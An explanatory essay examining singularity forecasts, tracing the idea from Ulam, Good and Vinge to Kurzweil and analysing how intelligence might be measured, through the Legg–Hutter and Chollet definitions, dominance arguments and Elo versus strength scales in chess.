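# Singularity forecasts and the measurement of machine intelligence

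## What a singularity forecast claims

A singularity forecast is a prediction that machines will soon surpass human intelligence and that progress will then become too fast for people to predict or follow. Forecasters call that point the Singularity. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1950s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in his books. By 2026, some people were saying that the Singularity had already begun. Many objections concern whether machines can think or whether progress will slow down. Another is that intelligence has no agreed unit of measurement, so it is hard to say what will grow, how fast, and when it will have grown enough.

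### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" in these forecasts comes from *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of the mathematician, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about how technology and ways of living kept changing faster, so that the world seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. The remark comes directly after von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science. It contains no reference to thinking machines and no date. The wording is Ulam's summary of the conversation, although Kurzweil later printed part of it as a quotation from von Neumann.

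The idea that machines would surpass people arose separately. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would before long "outstrip our feeble powers", and *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes the passage in a timeline of early arguments. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile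 enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Good's mechanism with Ulam's word, first in a 1983 magazine article and then in an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. The essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), described the Singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". It would be caused by the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence. Vinge saw four ways to create them: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He noted that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the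 essence of the Singularity, and thought that without it the world would merely get more technical riches than it could absorb.

Kurzweil's version is broader still. In the Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he defined the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly and people merge with their machines. He plotted the acceleration behind it from the origin of life onwards. In his later book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he uses the word more narrowly for the point, by 2045, at which people can connect their brains directly to AI.

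"Singularity" has thus meant a speeding-up of history, a chain of self-designing machines, a limit on foresight and a merger of brains with computers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), complained that people were mashing distinct schools of thought into "Singularity paste". The schools support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, someone who extends today's hardware curve to 2099 assumes that smarter machines will not change its pace, which contradicts Good, and that people can foresee a world run by minds greater than their own, which contradicts Vinge.

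### Three claims under one name

A typical forecast combines three claims: machines will pass human level, progress will then accelerate by itself, and this will happen by a certain date. A person can accept any one of these claims without accepting the others.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, is the clearest case. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years but thought runaway self-improvement improbable. One of his reasons is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving how you learn. The neural networks of the time were getting much better at recognising speech, but this did nothing to improve the learning algorithm, which people were improving slowly. That observation is now dated. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes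 AI's automation of AI research as something that has "only just begun". The distinction still holds, though, because a machine could beat every person at every task on some list and still have great difficulty building its successor.

The claims can also be split the other way. The conversation that Ulam reported was about acceleration and included nothing superhuman. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts both acceleration and superintelligence, meaning systems far above human level across nearly all cognitive tasks, but sees no break in history. Eden (2016) recounts in *The Singularity Controversy* that Chaisson regards the coming step as no more important than earlier steps towards complex systems, such as the emergence of life.

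Forecast dates are also hard to compare, because forecasters attach them to different events. Walsh's 30 or 40 years is the time until machines outdo people. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 is for the first greater-than-human intelligence, with the upheaval following perhaps a month or two later, or a day or two. Kurzweil's 2045 is now for a link between brain and computer. Each of these events could happen or fail to happen independently of the others, so the dates are not early and late estimates of one event.

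### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

People often use "exponential" for any growth that speeds up. This covers two quite different curves, only one of which has a mathematical singularity.

Exponential growth proceeds at a constant percentage per unit of time. The standard example is 2^t, which doubles whenever t rises by one but has a finite value at every finite date. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with the quantity itself. Walsh's example is 1/(1−t), whose rate of increase at any moment is the square of its current value. Its percentage growth rate is therefore ten times as high when its value is 10 as when its value is 1. The formula goes to infinity as t approaches 1.

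| t | 2^t | 1/(1−t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.87 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 2.00 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2 | no value |
| 10 | 1,024 | the formula no longer applies |

Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) credits the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff with an argument showing how self-improvement could produce the hyperbolic curve. The argument assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that machines as capable as people take over the research. After two years the machines run twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of research in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next takes three months, and so on. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, so an unlimited number of doublings fits within four years. With t in years and a starting speed of 1, the speed at each doubling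 is 1/(1−t/4), which is Walsh's curve stretched to reach infinity at t = 4.

The result depends on the premise that only the research takes time. If every doubling also needs, say, six months to build a new chip factory, and nothing shortens that, the intervals stop shrinking and growth becomes merely exponential.

Almost nobody expects any quantity to actually become infinite. Hutter, who defines a singularity as "infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time", thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent one in this strict sense. Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, and note that in finite natural systems friction usually turns such growth into an S-curve long before the date when it would reach infinity. Kurzweil conceded in 2005 that growth rates would stay finite, but argued that they would be so extreme that they would look like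 a rupture to people without enhanced brains.

This concession matters because a hyperbolic formula has a date built into it, the point where it stops giving an answer, while an exponential formula doesn't. Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with lily pads that double every few days and spread from less than one percent of a lake to all of it in about seven doublings. They fill the lake on a particular day because the lake has a particular size. The "knee" where an exponential curve seems to turn upwards doesn't provide a date either, because its position depends on how the axes are drawn. Anyone who forecasts a Singularity from exponential growth therefore has to take a threshold from somewhere else and defend it separately.

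### Orderings and numerical scales

Both curves also require that whatever is growing can be measured in numbers. A spectator can see who beat whom in a marathon from the finishing order, but needs the times to know whether the winner was ahead by a second or an hour. The finishing order is an ordering, and the times are a numerical scale. Either can serve as a metric, which is a stated rule that gives each competitor a position or a number so that two observers get the same result.

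Good's definition of the ultraintelligent machine requires little more than a ranking in which the machine is above every person at every intellectual activity, though "far surpass" also suggests a distance. The explosion requires more than a ranking, because each machine could be more intelligent than the one before whether the gains kept growing or dwindled to almost nothing. Forecasters also routinely speak in ratios. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), which rejects the hypothesis because of its growth assumptions, describes it as the view that self-improving machines will quickly become "orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and "ten times as intelligent" makes sense only on a numerical scale with a meaningful zero, which a ranking does not provide.

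### What every forecast has to contain

A forecast needs six parts to get from the present to a dated Singularity. Vinge's essay is a good example to analyze because it is more careful than most and still leaves several parts unspecified.

- A quantity, the thing that grows. For Vinge, as for Good, this is intelligence. Eden's survey found others in the literature, among them computations per second per dollar (Kurzweil) and the growth rate of the economy (Robin Hanson).
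- A scale on which to express the quantity. Vinge gives none. Eden goes further and treats superintelligence as the level at which IQ tests stop meaning anything, which would make the loss of the scale part of the event.
- A measured trend, to show that the quantity has in fact been growing. Vinge relied mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Hardware is a stand-in measure, something people can measure and use in place of intelligence, so the forecast also needs a rule for converting one into the other. The rule is not obvious. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, and they allow that capabilities may follow it exponentially, or only linearly, or somewhere in between.
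- A threshold, the level at which things change. Vinge's is "greater than human". Walsh asks which human: someone of average intelligence, or the smartest who ever lived?
- A feedback assumption, which states how much each gain speeds up the next. Vinge saw "no reason why" progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. That is a reason to take the possibility seriously. It does not give a rate.
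- A way to settle the outcome, that is, conditions which the forecaster fixes in advance and which decide whether the forecast came true. Vinge did better here than many of his successors. He gave a window of years, and he described what failure would look like: hardware curves that level off in the early 2000s, and machines that never "wake up". He gave no comparable test for success. Hutter doubts that there need be an obvious one, since outsiders might see only noise while participants, all sped up equally, might notice nothing unusual.

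Critics demand that forecasters make each of these parts explicit before anyone assesses the date. The date is when a trend, on some scale and with some amount of feedback, crosses a threshold, so a forecaster who quietly changes any of these can move the date without any new evidence about machines. Eden, who set out to study the dispute, reported that by 2009 the work had not produced satisfying results because it was still unclear which arguments the critics were attacking. His open questions include whether anyone can prove that AIs are becoming more intelligent. The demand applies to sceptics as well. Walsh denies that machine intelligence will grow exponentially "in an appropriate and reasonable scale", but he assumes such a scale exists without naming it, so his denial is as hard to check as the forecasts he rejects.

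## Which quantity "intelligence" names

Choosing a scale for intelligence requires first deciding which quantity to measure. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad focuses on Good's version of the hypothesis, in which the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents. He says Good's claim makes most sense if there is a single, unambiguous concept of general intelligence that people can coherently apply to machines.

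Thorstad grants both assumptions for the sake of argument and criticizes the growth assumptions instead. He thinks the doubts about general intelligence are reasonable but controversial, because many AI researchers use the concept. He does object to the idea that intelligence rises in proportion to hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so if the idea were right, computers became about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Thorstad asks anyone who believes this to explain what notion of intelligence makes it true, and why intelligence in that sense would do what the forecast needs, such as making machines proportionately better at designing other machines.

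A useful definition of intelligence has to be both measurable and relevant to an intelligence explosion, and most proposals do much better on one count than the other. If intelligence were defined as the number of transistors, the 33-million-fold increase would be true by definition, but nothing would follow about the ability to design anything. The definition "whatever it takes to design better machines" is obviously relevant, but it yields no number until someone says how to test for it.

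### The betterness explosion

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar objection in a satirical 2011 blog post. "The Betterness Explosion" imagines that people improve things slowly because they lack a grand unified theory of betterness. Whoever discovers the theory can use it to become healthier, richer and better organized, and also to improve the theory itself. After several rounds, the much better theory helps him start businesses, win elections or build weapons, and he may soon rule the world. The post concludes that it is very important for the first person to discover the theory to be nice.

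This is Good's argument with one word changed, and it is absurd. Hanson explained why in Richard Hanania's interview *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* (2023). He said that some abstractions describe a thing in the world with a "knob" that people can turn, while others only summarize what people want. Nobody looks for the betterness knob, because "better" describes people's reactions to things.

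Hanson then asked what kind of abstraction intelligence is. If it is the ability to do many kinds of mental task, then Walmart is intelligent, because it employs many capable people, and the United States is more intelligent still. In this sense intelligence is a general capacity, much like wealth. Firms use their wealth to get wealthier, but slowly and against many obstacles. In individual people, the word refers more narrowly to the correlation between being good at one mental task and being good at others. Something causes this correlation, perhaps faster or larger brains, and that cause could be adjustable. But a forecaster who relies on it has to explain what the corresponding cause is in a machine and how the machine would increase it in itself.

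He took a further reason for doubt from the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. Knowledge ranges from abstract to specific, and most useful knowledge is specific. Running a coal plant requires some knowledge of thermodynamics and a lot about that plant's pipes, staff and schedules. If getting better at things mostly means collecting such specific knowledge, then "more intelligence" is the sum of many small gains, and no single discovery provides them all.

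Readers of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, protested that he had rigged the comparison. One wrote that a better cup of tea, a better car and a better planet have no mechanism in common, so a theory of betterness is just a string of words, whereas different kinds of intelligent behaviour may well share a mechanism. (The same commenter quotes Hanson's answer: "theories of betterness can exist, but are unlikely to add great power".) Another reader thought that a machine could improve without any theory, by adding a batch of artificial neurons, checking whether it ran mazes better, and keeping the change if it did. Such trial and error needs a test, and a more sceptical reader doubted that a machine could have one, since it could not tell a more intelligent successor from a deranged one. That goes too far, because a chess program can play its successor and count the wins without understanding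 the moves. For tasks with no such clear result, however, the machine needs a metric as much as the forecaster does.

Improvements in AI since 2011 have also made Hanson's position look weaker. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) points out that experts used to ridicule the idea of adding "intelligence" to a machine in bulk, without hand-coding what linguists and neuroscientists knew. OpenAI tried more or less that, using more computing power and training data, and it worked. GPT-4 beats GPT-2 on both the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, the American university entrance test, although nobody built a separate module for each. Scale looks a lot like a knob for intelligence. But people turn it by spending money on chips and data, so Hanson's question about how a machine would turn it up for itself still needs an answer.

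In a separate exchange, Hanson proposed dropping intelligence altogether. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had warned in a book chapter about machines that surpass people in manufacturing, scientific discovery, social charisma and strategic action. In his reply, republished online as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import”*, Hanson replaced the machines in their warning with "descendants", and it read just as well. He concluded that the worry has little to do with how artificial or intelligent the successors are, and that it applies to any successors with greater capacity and different values, even if that capacity is raw physical power.

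Capacity is easier to observe than intelligence. Hanson notes that growth in capacity has historically appeared as rising population and, more recently, rising incomes, both of which people can count. But these are totals for a whole civilization, while a singularity forecast concerns particular machines. Replacing intelligence with capacity also loses Good's mechanism, because enormous strength doesn't give a machine any special talent for designing a stronger one. Hanson may be right that the danger doesn't depend on intelligence, but the explosion requires intelligence, or at least some mental ability that feeds back into design.

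### Many abilities and no single ranking

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence has many dimensions, so it makes no sense to call a machine smarter overall than people. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) gives a more careful version of this argument. It treats intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and a being can be excellent in some and very poor in others. To get a single score, someone has to divide mental life into types of task, decide how much each type counts, test the system on all of them and combine the results. If one model for doing this gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be another, about equally plausible, that gives a very different answer.

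Measuring intelligence against human abilities doesn't solve the problem. Apes presumably have some general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, and people cannot detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. This is awkward for forecasters because, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, intelligence can't grow exponentially if it has no linear ordering.

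Mental abilities may not be so separate, however. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT correlate at 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Psychologists call the general factor that summarizes such correlations *g*, and they disagree about whether it is a real thing in the brain. Noahpinion (2013) describes a dispute over this between the statistician Cosma Shalizi and a blogger who calls himself Dalliard. Shalizi argued that correlated tests will produce something that looks like *g* even if no such thing exists. For example, if people had 100 unrelated abilities and every test drew on a random 50 of them, any two tests would share about 25 abilities, so their scores would correlate at about 0.5 even though none of the abilities was general. Dalliard answered that if there were no *g*, psychologists should be able to design mental tests that don't correlate,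 which has proved extremely difficult.

A forecaster can stay out of this argument, because whether abilities share one cause matters little as long as they rise and fall together. Astral Codex Ten defends the word "intelligence" on these grounds by comparing it with "strength". Saying that Mike Tyson is stronger than the blogger's grandmother summarizes many facts about boxing, weights and grip. Whether he is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no answer if one of them wins at boxing and the other lifts more. Similarly, Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler, but there may be no answer to whether he is more intelligent than Beethoven. Strength is no tidier a concept than intelligence. The correlation between grip strength in people's two hands is 0.76, barely higher than the correlation between scores on the two halves of the SAT.

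The post also says that people should stop talking about "strength" if arm strength turned out to have nothing to do with grip strength or with winning fights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly say that putting intelligence on one scale destroys a huge amount of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. The two camps therefore largely agree that what matters is how strongly abilities correlate. If they correlate strongly, Model X and Model Y will rank almost everyone alike and the choice of weights will matter little, but otherwise the weights will decide the result.

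Human test scores cannot show which situation machines are in. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that IQ-type puzzles correlate with wider abilities in one species at best, and that language models already score above the human average on them without matching people at everything else. The evidence from machines themselves is mixed. Successive models have tended to improve on many tests together, yet Genewein and colleagues expect the abilities of real systems to be "jagged" compared with people's, and describe current models as superhuman in many respects but still not general enough. These findings can both be true, in which case it is easy to rank a new model above its predecessor but hard to rank either against a person, which is the comparison the forecast is about.

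### The Legg–Hutter measure

The most ambitious attempt to produce a single number comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In 2007 they defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action from everything the agent has done and observed so far.
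- μ is an environment, a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. A game of chess with a reward for winning is one example.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards add up to no more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Mathematicians call it the Kolmogorov complexity.
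- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so simple environments count most.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's intelligence, also between 0 and 1.

The agent starts without knowing which environment it is in, so it collects more reward if it learns quickly. Hutter argues that the formula therefore captures most traits of rational intelligence, such as planning, creativity and generalization, even though it has no explicit term for any of them.

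The weights do a lot of the work. Imagine a world with just three environments and two agents, with invented rewards. Agent A is good at spotting repeating patterns, while agent B is better in a maze and much better at bargaining. The weights depend on how many bits it takes to write each environment as a program, and that depends on the programming language. In the first language the three programs take 1, 2 and 3 bits, and in the second they take 3, 2 and 1. (Real programs would be far longer.)

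| Environment | Reward of A | Reward of B | Weight, first language | Weight, second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Maze | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bargaining | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

In the first language, A scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.575 and B scores 0.525, so A is more intelligent. In the second language, although both agents behave exactly as before, A scores 0.3125 and B scores 0.6375, about twice A's score.

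The actual definition uses a "reference machine", an idealized computer that runs the programs, in place of a programming language. The standard mathematical reason not to worry much about which machine to use is that any such machine can imitate any other by first loading an interpreter, so the two program lengths differ by no more than the interpreter's length. This makes little difference for very long programs, but the intelligence score puts most of its weight on short ones, where an interpreter of only 10 bits can change the weight of an environment by a factor of up to 2^10, or 1,024. The arbitrary weights that Chilson and Schwitzgebel complain about therefore remain, but now they come from the choice of machine. People could agree to use only simple, natural reference machines, but they would then have to agree on what counts as natural.

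Nobody can calculate the score exactly, either. To find K(μ), one has to be sure that no shorter program produces the same environment. Some of the shorter programs run for a very long time, and Turing proved that no general method can tell which of them will eventually stop. A researcher who finds a short program therefore knows that K is at most that long, but usually cannot rule out a shorter one. The sum also has infinitely many terms. The agent that gets the highest possible score, which Hutter named AIXI, is uncomputable too, so real machines can approach it but never reach it. (Whether a quantity with a ceiling can "explode" depends partly on how one stretches the scale.)

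Legg and Hutter themselves now use the measure loosely. In a Google DeepMind report with Genewein and other colleagues, they write that their use of the score "is not literal". They take from it the idea of a continuum from present systems through human level to AIXI, and suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the set to tasks of current and future human interest, or give those more weight. Either change makes the measure much more practical, but it also brings back the human-centred standard that the formula had avoided, and someone has to decide which tasks are of human interest.

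According to the report, AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts out knowing nothing in particular, so the fair comparison is with a language model's architecture and training procedure. A finished model should instead be compared with a version of AIXI that has seen the same training data. A company's chatbot and the method that produced it could therefore get quite different scores.

### Chollet's measure of learning

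The difference between knowing and learning is central to the definition that the AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019. In the summary given by Thorstad, who offers it as one way to quantify intelligence, Chollet's measure is the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how hard it was to generalize from that experience. Leaving out the averaging over tasks and training histories, the core of it is a fraction:

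efficiency = difficulty of generalization ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The calculation starts from a fixed level of skill, such as winning most games against a certain opponent. Prior knowledge is the relevant information the designers built in, and experience is the relevant information the system picked up in training. Difficulty increases as the test situations differ more from anything in the training. A system is highly intelligent if it reaches the required skill from little information in unfamiliar situations, so one that needs to be given the solution in advance is not highly intelligent, however well it performs.

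Two imaginary game-players show how far this departs from Legg and Hutter's measure. The Library starts with an expert strategy for each of three board games and wins 90% of its matches in each from the first day. The Learner starts with only basic notions such as counting and taking turns, and works out each game by playing. Counting its early defeats, it wins 70% of its matches in each game. If the reward is the share of matches won, the Legg–Hutter measure over these three games ranks the Library higher whatever the weights, because the Library has the higher win rate in every game.

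In this example, the required level of skill is 70%. To reach it, the Library needed 90 units of built-in information and no experience, while the Learner needed 5 built-in units and 15 of experience. If generalizing was equally difficult for both and counts as 1, the Library scores 1/90, or about 0.011, and the Learner scores 1/20, or 0.05. The Learner is therefore 4.5 times as intelligent on this measure. Treating the difficulty as equal favors the Library, which never had to generalize.

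The two definitions are closer in theory than this example suggests. Nobody could program in a strategy for every computable environment, so only an agent that learns can get a high Legg–Hutter score across all of them. But people can only test agents on short lists of tasks, and there the two definitions can give different results. Chollet created the ARC puzzles to test for the kind of learning he had in mind.

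It is not obvious which definition a singularity forecaster should use. A machine's customers and rivals will care what it can do, not how much training it took. But research keeps producing new problems, so a machine meant to design its successors seems to need some of the learning efficiency that Chollet measures. Chilson and Schwitzgebel connect this split with the one psychologists make between crystallized intelligence (accumulated knowledge and skill) and fluid intelligence (flexible reasoning). They see no principled way to weigh one against the other. A forecaster can still choose, but the choice may affect the predicted date, because a company can give a machine more skills by training it on more material without making it learn more efficiently.

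### Growth without a definition

In a 2010 article on the singularity, the philosopher David Chalmers tried to avoid having to say what intelligence is by relying on cognitive capacities that are easier to define. In Hutter's summary, the argument is that there is something like intelligence, that many cognitive capacities correlate with it, and that those capacities might explode, so intelligence might explode too.

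Hutter calls this clever and mostly agrees with it, but objects that it leaves people unable to say what an explosion would look like, or even whether one had happened. Speed tends to go with intelligence, but Hutter thinks a pure gain in speed need not be a gain in intelligence, so a program that always gives the same answers as another, only faster, may not be more intelligent. He therefore looks for a definition.

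The fourth step also doesn't follow directly from the third, because capacities that correlate in people may not correlate in machines. Schoolchildren who are good at arithmetic tend to have other strong mental abilities, but computers became millions of times faster at arithmetic than any person without becoming better conversationalists. An explosion in one correlated capacity is good evidence of an explosion in intelligence only if the correlation holds in machines and continues to hold far beyond the range observed so far.

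A forecaster can avoid this gap by choosing the right capacity and leaving out the fourth step. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of steroids locked in a box with a very tight lid. A person strong enough to open the box can take the steroids and become stronger, so a "strength explosion" is possible, and there is nothing mystical about it. The only kind of strength that matters here is the ability to open that lid. In an intelligence explosion, the corresponding ability is designing better AI systems, which is narrower than intelligence and easier to test.

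Thorstad thinks that Chalmers switches between intelligence and the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers holds that any gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in this design capacity. His example is Alan Turing, whose design capacity he says differed relatively little from an average person's, yet Turing's work led to the computer while the average person's led to nothing important. Thorstad replies that this example compares design ability, and that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't design anything similar. He thinks that talking about design capacity throughout doesn't help either, because it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything at all, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small.

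The remark about Turing's machines is true of the 1940s but not of the present. Genewein and colleagues list faster matrix-multiplication algorithms and improvements to production chip circuits among the things AI systems have already devised. So machines now have some "ability to design AI systems", and researchers can try to measure it. This seems to be the forecaster's best fix, but a machine that is superb at AI research might still be mediocre at diplomacy or medicine. The forecaster therefore needs a further argument to get from runaway progress in AI design to machines that surpass people in general.

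### Better at every task

Good's paper offers another way to manage without a definition. His ultraintelligent machine surpasses people in *all* intellectual activities, and if one system beats another at everything, nobody has to decide which activities count for more. Mathematicians call this dominance. An agent C added to the three-environment world might score 0.95 for patterns, 0.75 in the maze and 0.85 for bargaining. C beats both A and B in every row of the table, so its weighted total is higher than theirs in both languages and in any other. Model X and Model Y must therefore both rank C above A and B. This is a strong reply to the many-abilities objection, since it produces a ranking even if abilities are many and all weights are arbitrary.

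Strict dominance ranks very few pairs, however. It does not even put people above chimpanzees, since, as Astral Codex Ten admits, humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees in every way. Dominance also gets harder to achieve as the list of tasks grows. If a machine has a 99% chance of beating people at each of 100 tasks, and the results are independent, the chance that it beats them at all 100 is only 37%. With 1,000 tasks it is less than one in 20,000. Correlations between abilities raise these odds, so the dominance reply works best where abilities rise together, which is also where the choice of weights matters least.

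If the list includes every computable task, dominance is impossible. When two agents behave differently, there is a first situation in which their choices differ, and someone can write an environment that leads to that situation and rewards only the generally weaker agent's choice. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* mentions theorems of this type, called "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no computable intelligence can do well in all environments. It calls them uninteresting because people only need an intelligence that does well in most or almost all environments. It gives more weight to the possibility that a generalist might turn out to be pitifully bad compared with specialists, but suggests that building the generalist by networking specialists together could avoid this.

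So the claim has to change from "every task" to "nearly every task that people care about". Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence this way, as superhuman ability across "virtually all" tasks and domains of human interest. Suppose that agent C gets only 0.75 for bargaining, slightly less than B's 0.8. B can now come out ahead of C, but only if the weight of bargaining is greater than the sum of the maze's weight and nine times the weight of patterns. If one picks the three weights at random, with every division of the total equally likely, this happens 5% of the time, while A comes out ahead of B 23% of the time. Near-dominance therefore gives a ranking that is hard to overturn, although the exact percentages depend on how one divides mental life into tasks.

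A small exception can still matter a lot for the forecast. If people remain better than machines at one task needed to build the next machine, further improvement has to wait for people, however the other 999 comparisons turn out. Dominance also protects a ranking only against changes in the weights, not against a change in what is being measured. The Library beat the Learner at every game but was less intelligent on Chollet's definition, which measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

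Even perfect dominance only ranks agents, but describing an intelligence explosion requires a numerical scale. With its original scores, agent C beats agent B under any weighting, but its lead is 0.24 in the first language and 0.09 in the second.

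## How the choice of scale can create or remove an explosion

Even if everyone agreed on a complete ranking of people and machines by intelligence, a forecaster would still have to assign numbers to the ranking to draw a growth curve. Infinitely many scales preserve the same order, and depending on which one the forecaster chooses, the curve can be a straight line, an exponential, or one that flattens out.

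Walsh mentions this only in passing, before he argues against the Singularity. His quibble, as he calls it, is that in "logspace" exponential growth in intelligence is "merely linear". (A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal multiples, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 become 0, 1, 2 and 3.) With money this would be a quibble, because a fortune still consists of dollars even if an economist plots it on a logarithmic axis to make the graph easier to read. Intelligence has no established unit like the dollar, so if one scale is the logarithm of another, nobody can yet say which of them measures the quantity itself.

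### The same chess games on several scales

Chess is a good place to see the problem, because hardly anyone disputes who the better players are. The usual yardstick is the Elo rating. The system assumes, as Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, explain, that the likely result of a game depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. In the usual chess units the rule is:

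A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players each expect 0.5, and a player 400 points ahead expects 0.91.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength. In the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests, the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. A player with three times your strength beats you three times out of four. Strength is 10^(Elo/400), up to a constant factor, so a gain of 400 Elo points multiplies strength by ten.

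*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) reports that chess programs gained around fifty Elo points a year over four decades. The table follows an imaginary program that gains exactly fifty points every year. It plays two opponents who never improve: a rival who has the same rating at the start, and a champion rated 800 points above that.

| Year | Elo points gained | Strength (start = 1) | Expected score against the rival | Expected score against the champion |
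|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 200 | 3.2 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 400 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 600 | 32 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 800 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 316 | 0.997 | 0.76 |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.91 |

The same games can correctly be described as showing linear growth, exponential growth or levelling off, depending on the measure. The program's Elo rises in a straight line, while its strength grows exponentially, by about 33% a year. Its score against the rival levels off, rising by 0.41 in the first eight years and only 0.08 in the next eight. Its score against the champion seems flat for years, then rises quickly before it also levels off.

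Published conclusions can depend on this choice. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times as much computing power went with a gain of 242 Elo points. Their main result is that linear improvements in chess and four other fields require exponential increases in computing power. They contrast this with the power law that economists usually assume, in which multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. But a gain of 242 Elo points multiplies strength by about four, so the relationship between computing power and strength is a power law, with each tenfold increase in computing power making programs about four times as strong.

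Thompson and colleagues also fit a power law to the Elo numbers themselves and get an exponent of 0.05, which means that 1% more computing power goes with about 0.05% more Elo. They compare this with estimates of 0.25 to 0.4 for physical capital in national economies, and conclude that an extra unit of physical capital does far more good. The trouble is that Elo has no natural zero. Adding 2,000 points to everybody's rating would leave every prediction about every game unchanged, but it would halve the exponent for a program that started with a rating of 2,000. If one uses strength instead, the exponent is about 0.6, and computing power comes out well ahead of physical capital. (Their weather results are on firmer ground, because a forecast error of zero degrees means the same thing to everyone.)

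### Looking for the right scale

Game results can't tell us whether Elo or strength is the right scale, because the two make identical predictions about every game. They can show, however, that both fit badly. Elo assumes that advantages add up, so if Ann is 100 points better than Bea, and Bea is 100 points better than Cal, Ann must be 200 points better than Cal. Bertrand and colleagues show that this assumption can fail even when the ranking is perfectly clear.

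Suppose that Ann beats Bea and Cal 55% of the time each, while Bea beats Cal 95% of the time. Ann is the best player, since she is favored against both of the others. But if all three play each other equally often, Ann averages 0.55 and Bea averages 0.70, because Bea beats Cal far more often than Ann does. The best-fitting Elo ratings then put Bea about 77 points above Ann and predict that Bea will win 61% of their games, when she actually wins 45%. Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, which predicts real games better but leaves a forecaster with two curves instead of one.

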